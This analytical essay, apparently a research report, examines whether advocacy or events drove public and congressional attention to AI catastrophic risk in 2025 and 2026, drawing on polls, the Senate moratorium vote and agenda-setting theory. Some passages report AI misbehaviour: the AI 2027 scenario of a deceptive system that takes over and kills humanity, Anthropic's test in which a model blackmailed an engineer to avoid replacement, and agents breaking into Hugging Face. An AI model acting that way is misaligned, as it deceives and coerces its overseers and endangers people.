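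| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos and restricts access to it | AI company | In part |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody's plan | Yes |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, and Sanders announces his superintelligence ban | AI company and a senator | Yes |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | A company employee | Yes |

Some of these labels are debatable. Nobody planned Adam Raine's death, but his parents chose to sue, and an advocacy group, the Tech Justice Law Project, supplied some of their lawyers. Anthropic chose to publish an embarrassing test result. Coxon wanted to warn the public, as advocates do, but people listened because he had worked for the company he criticized.

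Advocates were responsible for only three of the 11 events in 2025, but all three were directly about catastrophe.

### DeepSeek and Paris

DeepSeek's R1 rivaled the best American reasoning models at a much lower price, and anyone could download it. A week after R1's release, the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Most coverage was about whether China had caught up. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day R1 came out, and a Chinese success gave his supporters another argument against restrictions.

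The Paris summit followed the summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, but the French hosts took "safety" out of the title. Vice President Vance said he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the event a missed opportunity.

Three weeks later, YouGov found that 37% of Americans were concerned about AI causing human extinction, down nine points from April 2023. So two big AI stories in a row had not revived that concern.

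### A scenario and a blackmail test

By the end of June, the share had risen to 43%. Two publications from those months dealt directly with AI escaping human control.

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly, wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander and three others. In the story, OpenBrain uses each AI system to help build the next, which keeps speeding up its research. By early 2027 it has a system that programs better than any person, and by autumn one that is better at AI research. Staff then find evidence that the newest system has been deceiving them and may be working toward its own goals. A committee must decide whether to stop using it, with a Chinese rival only a couple of months behind.

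Readers can choose between two endings. If the committee presses on, the AI cooperates until it no longer needs people, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. If the committee slows down, the company rebuilds its AI so that people can read its reasoning, and humanity survives, but a handful of officials and executives control the most powerful systems. The story was presented as a best guess, and even sympathetic readers thought its timetable too fast.

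The story showed how a catastrophe could happen, which the one-sentence statement of 2023 could not do. It also reached the White House. Vance had read it before the interview in which he cited China as a reason to doubt that a pause was possible.

Anthropic published the report when it released Claude Opus 4. In the test, the model worked as an assistant at an invented company and read emails showing that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to expose him, including in 84% of runs where the emails implied that the replacement shared its values. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the result does not show that Claude blackmails real users. In June, the company published similar results for several competitors' models. The experiment was easy to explain in a headline, and within five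 weeks of the release Representative Neal Dunn asked Clark about it.

The timing of the polls slightly favors the test over the story as an explanation for the rise, because most of that spring's increase in the share who expect AI to harm society came after April. But that share comes from a different poll question, its results are noisy, and Americans also heard a good deal that spring about AI taking their jobs.

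### The 99 to 1 vote

The proposed moratorium on state AI laws was the biggest threat to advocates in 2025. The House included a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws in President Trump's budget bill, which it passed by a single vote on 22 May. Blocking state AI laws was a top priority for companies such as Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it.

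Senate rules bar most provisions without a budgetary purpose from such a bill, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition for federal money. Only states that gave up regulating AI would get subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. According to PBS, a last version cut the period to five years and tried to exempt some popular laws, such as those protecting children or country musicians.

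Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats. If every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republicans would be enough to remove it, and The Texas Tribune (2025) named Rand Paul of Kentucky, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee as determined opponents. Blackburn then agreed to the five-year version, which could have left the opponents one vote short, but she changed her mind within about a day.

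The transcript in the Congressional Record (2025) shows why the final margin was so lopsided. Cruz told the Senate that his deal with Blackburn would have passed easily, and blamed its collapse on "outside interests", among them China, Newsom and a teachers' union leader. He acknowledged that many colleagues would rather not vote, and suggested removing the provision by voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call. Cruz then voted to remove the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The 99–1 tally shows that almost no senators wanted to go on record defending a lost cause, not that 99 of them had opposed the moratorium all along.

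Cruz and Blackburn were the only senators who spoke in the debate on the amendment, and neither mentioned catastrophic risk. Blackburn said that Congress had failed to pass laws on new technology while the states were protecting children online and performers' voices and likenesses. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes a statement in which she warned that technology companies could continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". A week later, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025), she gave examples of state laws, including a Tennessee law on AI imitations of singers, an Arkansas law on sexually explicit images and a North Dakota law against stalking people with robots or drones.

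Other Republicans objected on principle to Washington overruling the states. Johnson told the Washington Examiner that he was "all for federalism" and had little faith in Congress's ability to write laws on AI. Hawley vowed to kill the provision and told NOTUS that he had thought Republicans were the party of individual rights. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans also disliked putting popular internet grants at risk.

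Democrats talked mostly about consumers, children and the power of technology companies. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, cited state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. She objected that the five-year compromise would shield companies from lawsuits. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes her calling it "Section 230 on steroids", after the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The compromise's text supports her concern, because it would have spared a state's child-safety law only if that law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), Edward Markey of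 Massachusetts said the vote showed that Congress would not "sell out our kids and local communities".

The most detailed Democratic case is *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), a floor speech of 3 June that the Congressional Record prints under Jeff Merkley's name. The speaker feared that states could no longer stop companies from advertising dangerous weight-loss drugs to teenage girls, using algorithms to deny medical care to older people, or screening job applicants with biased software. He did not mention extinction or loss of control.

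The argument closest to one about catastrophic risk came from the House. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had voted for the budget bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium. IAPP quotes her calling the moratorium a violation of states' rights and adding that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes a politician who refused to vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines" at the expense of federalism. Skynet is the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, but this objection, too, was about the states' right to make laws.

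Some of the senators may have had worries they did not voice. Hawley took the risks of AI seriously in other settings, and an argument about state power was more likely to win over his Republican colleagues. Advocates made the same choice. In Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025), Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, objected by pointing to harms that were already happening.

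The vote still mattered for catastrophic risk. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which California could not have enforced for a decade under the House version of the moratorium. The moratorium's opponents included 17 Republican governors, about 40 state attorneys general, and groups as far apart as the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. By defending state laws on child safety and deepfakes, they also protected the laws on mass-casualty risks, without having to persuade any senator that AI might kill everyone.

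### A lawsuit, a book and a statement

Lawsuits over chatbots and teenagers had begun in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The Raine family's suit against OpenAI in August 2025 drew much more attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" rose from almost nothing that month. On 16 September, parents from both cases testified before a Senate subcommittee. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out the same day, so AI news that week could have been about either teenage suicide or human extinction.

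A month later, in *Apocalypse Now?*, the Fox News media critic Howard Kurtz (2025) asked why journalists were "suddenly freaking out". He described a year of cheerful chatbot coverage that had turned darker, citing a *New York Times* essay about an AI prompt that could end the world, a *Washington Post* article asking whether AI would destroy humanity, and disturbing videos of dead celebrities made with OpenAI's new video generator. This is one columnist's impression, but he wrote it before the superintelligence statement came out, so the statement cannot have caused the change he noticed.

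One detail in his column also suggests that the warnings were not new. The *Times* essay quoted Yoshua Bengio as saying he had trouble sleeping because he feared an AI would design a lethal pathogen. Bengio had told the essay's author this in 2024, when journalists had supposedly lost interest.

The Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Unlike the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, it has no time limit, but it leaves companies free to build less ambitious systems. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said in an institute press release that people wanted powerful AI tools for science and medicine, but that companies were racing to build something designed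 to replace people.

The signatories were unusually varied. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Steve Bannon and Hinton. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including religious leaders and five Nobel laureates.

| When | Signatures |
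| --- | --- |
| At launch, 22 October 2025 | More than 800 |
| Later the same day | More than 15,000 |
| Soon after launch | More than 50,000 |
| June 2026 | 134,015 |

The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) gives the first number. The Future of Life Institute (2025) announced the second, and its website gives the final total. That total is more than four times the pause letter's 31,810, although the organizers counted the signatures themselves in both cases. The new statement also gained support for longer. Most of its signatures came after the first 50,000, whereas most of the pause letter's signers had signed within six weeks.

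The Associated Press, Fox News, CNBC, CBS, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* all covered the launch, and the celebrities gave editors a reason to run the story. Nobody seems to have measured how long the coverage lasted. Concern about extinction barely changed between June 2025 and YouGov's next survey in spring 2026, so the polls show no clear effect from the lawsuit, the book and the statement combined.

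### What members of Congress said about AGI

Politicians may have responded more than the public did. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an analysis posted online around the turn of 2026, is the only attempt to cover every member of Congress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that is as capable as people at most mental work. For about $300, the analyst had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each member's public statements on AI, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o score the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to all of humanity, and how far the rivalry with China drove their views.

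Claude found no substantial statements about AI from 151 of the 535 members of Congress, more than a quarter. The analyst counted roughly 20 members, or 4%, as convinced that AGI is a serious prospect, and listed 21 by name.

| Concerned about AI safety? | Members listed | Party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes, or mostly | 11 | 8 Democrats, 2 Republicans, 1 independent |
| Partly, or perhaps | 3 | 1 Democrat, 2 Republicans |
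| No, or not clearly | 7 | 1 Democrat, 6 Republicans |

The analysis doesn't count how many members mention extinction. The 11 are the nearest substitute, but "safety" can cover much smaller dangers. Of the remarks quoted in the post, only Representative Ted Lieu's warning that AI could "destroy the world, literally" comes close to mentioning extinction. A member could also mention extinction without being one of the 11.

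The list has ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, so belief in AGI did not follow party lines, though worry about it did to some extent. All seven members in the bottom row talked mainly or only about beating China, as did much of the June hearing. Most of the 11 members who worried about humanity as a whole were Democrats, which troubled the analyst for the same reason that PauseAI's organizers fear polarization. In a group that small, a few speeches could change the pattern.

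The analyst admits that the scores are noisy and the code was written hastily, but checked every quotation in the post and found few fabrications when checking others in the data. The list includes Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Moran but misses others, such as Dunn, who had pressed Clark about the blackmail test. One reader who works in policy warned that what politicians say can differ from how they vote, and that some of the most articulate are the closest to special interests. The analysis was done only once, so it can't show whether the number grew during 2025.

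### The same pattern in 2026

The events of 2026 were more serious, and Congress reacted faster. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was so good at breaking computer security that only selected customers could use it. Days later, a House subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) on Representative Dave Min's website. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone thought the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of the think tank ITIF, replied that he did not think AI would kill people but that the government should seriously fund safety research. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI. Sanders cited the break-in when he proposed a ban on superintelligence on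 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to do so.

Coxon resigned five days later, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Common Dreams reported that two Anthropic colleagues backed him, and that one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance above 10% within ten years. By 10 September, sources had told the news site Semafor that Amy Klobuchar, John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, and that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the reason. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that OpenAI had emailed congressional offices the day before to ask for safety legislation. Two days is very little time to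 start a bill, so the resignation may have sped up work that the break-in and the companies' lobbying had already made likely. Still, Cruz had spent June 2025 trying to stop the states from regulating AI, and no advocate's memo had changed his position in between. In September, critics pointed out that the Senate committee Cruz chaired had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months, and by December Congress had not passed a comprehensive law.

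In both years, the largest rises in attention followed disclosures from inside AI companies, accidents involving their systems, or harm to people the public could name. Concern about extinction recovered in the months around Anthropic's blackmail report. Searches for regulation jumped after the Raine lawsuit, and Coxon's post reached 100 million views two months after the break-in. *AI 2027* is the only advocacy project that preceded a measured rise, and the blackmail test took place in the same months. For the summer and autumn of 2026, the evidence is view counts and politicians' behavior, because YouGov's latest survey on extinction ended on 2 April, before Anthropic announced Mythos.

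## How far advocates' effect can be separated from events

Even if events did more than campaigns to bring attention back, advocates may have shaped how people understood those events, or had laws and arguments ready when they happened. Advocates play very different roles in two of political science's best-known accounts of such swings in attention.

### The issue-attention cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that Americans rarely pay close attention to any domestic issue for long, even one of crucial importance. An issue leaps into prominence, stays there briefly and fades, usually unsolved. The long extract from his article in *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) describes five stages:

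1. Some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed the problem.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that somebody can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realize how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, others push a frightening subject out of their minds, and others get bored, while a newer issue takes over the headlines.
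5. The issue enters a long period of low attention with occasional revivals.

Downs thought an issue that has passed its peak still gets more attention, on average, than a problem the public has never discovered. Agencies and programs from the peak years usually survive, and the old issue can return as part of a newer one.

On this account, attention to AI catastrophe would have fallen in 2024 however much MIRI had published. Downs would have expected short revivals in 2025, safety institutes that lasted after coverage declined, and renewed attention to the risk through other subjects, such as China or child safety. All three happened. Extinction risk also resembles the problems he thought most likely to fade from public attention. Few people are suffering from it yet, powerful companies and many ordinary users benefit from the technology, and television has little to show between dramatic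 events.

The account fits less well in other ways. Downs expected "euphoric enthusiasm" about solving the problem to accompany the alarm, and there was little of that in 2023. He also thought interest fell when people realized what they would have to give up to solve the problem, but no poll shows that this was why Americans lost interest in a pause in 2024. He let the stages vary in length, so a revival after either six months or six years would fit.

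*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), by the political scientists Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood, tested part of the idea and found that government organizational activity peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. The AI safety institutes follow this pattern, since Britain and the United States set up the first ones in late 2023.

### Policy windows

John Kingdon, who studied the US federal government, gave prepared people a larger role in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described policymaking as three separate streams of problems, proposals and politics. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarize his idea of a policy window as an often brief chance to join the streams.

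Specialists try out ideas over lunch, in papers, at hearings and in draft bills, and revise them after each reaction. Kingdon called this "softening up" and thought it often took years, according to extracts from his book in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*. Politicians' attention moves much faster. Once a policy window opens, it is "too late to develop a new proposal from scratch", according to a passage from the book quoted in Cairney's *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2018). Advocates therefore "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Kingdon compared them to surfers, who need skill to ride a wave but cannot create it.

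He did allow that advocates sometimes help to open a window. His list of causes includes pressure campaigns by interest groups, along with elections, changes of administration and swings in the national mood. Cairney reports that later research attributes more influence to advocates in smaller places, because one person can define the problem, propose the solution and win over the officials. Even so, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that most windows close before anyone can use them.

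For 2024, Kingdon's account implies few new federal laws and many bills that would be drafted and amended but fail, as SB 1047 did. For 2025, it implies that advocates would succeed where an event or election created an opening and they already had an acceptable text, and more often in state capitals than in Washington. SB 53 fits both expectations. Opponents can use such openings too, as they did after the change of president in January 2025.

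Downs wrote mainly about public interest and Kingdon about what governments adopt, so both could be right. The difference matters most to advocates in a quiet year. If both are right, work done then cannot hold the public's attention, but it helps determine which proposals are available when attention returns.

### Four tests of cause and effect

Either account could be correct even if a particular campaign achieved nothing. Researchers can check for an effect by asking whether the campaign came before the change, whether more campaigning brought more change, whether places with different strategies had different results, and whether campaigning was assigned at random.

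Timing can rule out a cause but not confirm one. It rules out *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the superintelligence statement as causes of the recovery in concern about extinction, but it cannot separate the effect of *AI 2027* from that of Anthropic's blackmail test. The timing fits inside lobbying better, since ControlAI briefed many parliamentarians before they signed its statement, and SB 1047 preceded SB 53. It fits reframing around child safety less well, because Trippenbach and colleagues did not publish their advice to lead with stories like Adam Raine's until November 2025, after public interest had jumped in August.

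ControlAI also has the best evidence that more effort brings more change. Its list of supporters grew as it gave more briefings, although parliamentarians chose whether to accept them.

The evidence that public campaigners had an effect is weaker. Concern about extinction rose more in the spring of 2025 than in the nine months that followed, when campaigners had a bestseller, a celebrity statement and more paid creators. Campaigners also tend to do more when their subject is in the news, because donors give more and editors return more calls. Spending and coverage could therefore rise together even if the spending had no effect. Nobody seems to have counted how often advocates used each argument, so there is no measure of the effort put into reframing to compare with the results.

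Comparing places is also hard because advocates choose strategies to suit each place. If ControlAI in Britain and CeSIA in France got different results, the two political systems could be the reason. American states are easier to compare because they share much of the same news. California and New York, where advocates pushed detailed bills, passed laws on the most advanced models in 2025, and Congress passed none. But Democrats controlled both state governments, and Republicans controlled Congress. The comparison also gives little sign that the fight over SB 1047 raised visibility, since Californians had heard about as much about AI during it as Americans in general.

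Random assignment avoids these problems because chance decides who is exposed to the advocacy. The closest evidence of this kind comes from Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which headlines about catastrophe raised concern about it. The experiments show that a warning can influence people who read it in an online survey, but they don't show that a year of campaigning influenced a country.

Nobody seems to have randomized a whole strategy, though ControlAI could come close by drawing lots to decide which members of Parliament to invite first. If 10% of the invited members signed and 2% of the others did, about 135 members in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably, and the House of Commons has 650. Supporters who recruited colleagues from the other group would make the comparison less clear, but it would still be better evidence than any available now.

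Researchers can estimate the effect of protests by comparing rainy cities with dry ones, because rain keeps marchers at home for reasons unrelated to local opinion. PauseAI's 2024 protests were too small for this method.

### What a national poll can detect

National polls are the usual evidence that a campaign worked or failed, but they are too imprecise to detect a modest success. Suppose a campaign reaches 5% of adults and persuades a fifth of them to say they are concerned about extinction. The national share who say so rises by one percentage point (0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01). In the United States, that would mean reaching about 13 million adults and persuading 2.6 million, nearly 20 times the number who had signed the superintelligence statement by June 2026.

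A pollster interviews 1,000 people before the campaign and another 1,000 afterward. If about half of the respondents are concerned, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 2.2 points. Sampling error alone will produce a gap of up to about 4.4 points (1.96 standard errors) in 95 of every 100 such comparisons, so the pollster can't distinguish a one-point rise from no change.

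A reliable test would need many more people. Statisticians usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which for a change of one percentage point requires about 39,000 people in each wave. The formula is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.01², where 0.84 is the allowance for the 80% chance.

| People in each wave | Smallest gap that stands out from chance | How often a real one-point rise would stand out |
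| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 7% |
| 5,000 | 2.0 points | 17% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 29% |
| 20,000 | 1.0 point | 52% |
| 39,000 | 0.7 points | 80% |

These figures assume simple random samples. A pollster that weights its sample as heavily as YouGov did in June 2025 would need nearly twice as many people. With 1,000 people in each wave, the second poll would show a fall about a third of the time, even though the campaign had worked.

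Ordinary polls can rule out only large effects. For example, they make it unlikely that Yudkowsky and Soares's book raised national concern by ten points, but a one-point rise remains possible. A flat poll therefore does not prove that a campaign failed. It does not prove success either, because a campaign that persuaded nobody would usually produce the same result.

Smaller surveys can detect the same campaign if they ask a different question or different people. In The Argument's 2026 poll, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. If a campaign raised that to 7%, surveying about 9,500 people in each wave would be enough to detect the change, because there is less random variation when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Testing the message directly would take even fewer people. If a video persuades a fifth of its viewers, researchers could probably detect the effect by showing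 it to 100 randomly chosen people and comparing them with 100 who had not seen it.

Even a poll of 39,000 people would not show what caused a change in opinion. YouGov's extinction figure fell nine points and then rose eight, and no campaign demonstrably caused either change. A one-point effect from advocacy could easily go unnoticed among changes of that size.

### Were the groups of 2024 ready for 2025?

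If Kingdon is right, advocates can do useful work in a year when few people are listening. The case that they did so in 2024 depends on four claims: that they built up texts, staff or contacts that year, that attention later returned for other reasons, that by then it was too late to start from nothing, and that the result would have been different without what they had built.

There is good evidence that advocates laid the groundwork for later efforts. The fight over SB 1047 left its supporters with a draft, a list of objections and a senator willing to try again. ControlAI had begun its briefings, and MIRI had begun its book. This preparation did not always last. The Center for AI Policy, for example, closed in 2025.

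Events probably did the most to bring attention back to catastrophic risk, although *AI 2027* may have helped. If advocacy groups were mainly waiting for events, they can't also take credit for keeping the risk in public view during 2024.

It is less clear that newcomers would have been too late. Wiener introduced SB 53 less than four months after the veto, which would have been harder without SB 1047. But Sanders proposed his ban on superintelligence within two months of the Hugging Face break-in, so a politician can produce even a drastic proposal quickly, though getting one adopted is much harder. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), one cost of a badly managed agenda is that policy windows close before workable solutions have enough evidence behind them.

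The claim that advocates' preparation changed the result is strongest for SB 53, which built on SB 1047 and gave New York a text to copy. Cairney calls such copying importing a "pre-softened" solution, which politicians elsewhere have already argued over and revised. The claim is weak for the moratorium, which senators removed for reasons that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

A serious objection to the preparedness argument is that it fits any outcome. If a bill passes, one can say that preparation worked. If the bill fails, one can say that preparation softened up politicians for the next one, and if no window opens, that the advocates are still waiting. Kingdon's theory makes this reasoning easy because it is so flexible. Cairney complains that most scholars use the metaphor of streams and windows superficially and rarely connect it systematically to evidence.

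Advocates could answer the objection by publishing a draft, predicting what kind of event would improve its chances of adoption, and setting a date by which they would admit failure if the prediction hadn't come true. Outsiders could also list every federal AI proposal in circulation in June 2026, just before the Hugging Face break-in, and later compare their progress with that of newer ones. If the newer ones did equally well, years of preparation made little difference.

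### Lasting effects in other movements

The environment is the best case for comparison because Downs used it as his example. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern*, published by a Washington research institute, reviews a decade of American polls and finds that people had largely stopped naming pollution when asked open questions about the biggest problems, but still supported environmental protection. A later review, Resources' *Public opinion on the environment*, found that concern for the environment had spread from limited groups to nearly everyone, although most people knew little about the bills meant to protect it.

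People stayed concerned about the environment after it stopped being a prominent issue, as they seem to have stayed generally uneasy about AI in 2024. Politicians could still act on the environment, which is encouraging for advocates working in years when their issue gets little attention. But the polls do not show how much of the change campaigners caused. Americans could also see smog and dirty rivers, whereas they have no comparable visible evidence of catastrophic AI risk.

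New institutions can help an issue last, but they are not permanent. Downs cited the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of the War on Poverty and was still operating after the public had lost interest. The Nixon administration began to dismantle it in 1973, a year after his article came out. AI safety institutes that depend on a president's support could be dismantled in the same way.

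Trippenbach and colleagues, who are more optimistic, cite research on civil rights, climate and gun rights as evidence that campaigns have put issues on the political agenda. They also cite a count of nearly 300 American interest groups that historians and others have credited with a policy change since 1945. But the count does not show how many other groups tried and failed. Being credited with a change is also much weaker evidence of influence than a comparison with what would have happened without the group. CeSIA has the same difficulty with its private memos.

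Confrontational protest may also have delayed benefits for others, as Social Change Lab argues about Insulate Britain. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, prefers the example of the antislavery movement, which combined lobbying with growing public support. According to Transformer, campaigners formed the Committee for the Abolition of the Slave Trade in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Full abolition took about three more decades. Two years after the committee formed, roughly the time that has passed since 2024, there was still no ban. The comparison is a reason for patience, but advocates who expect superintelligence within a few years do not think they have two decades to wait.
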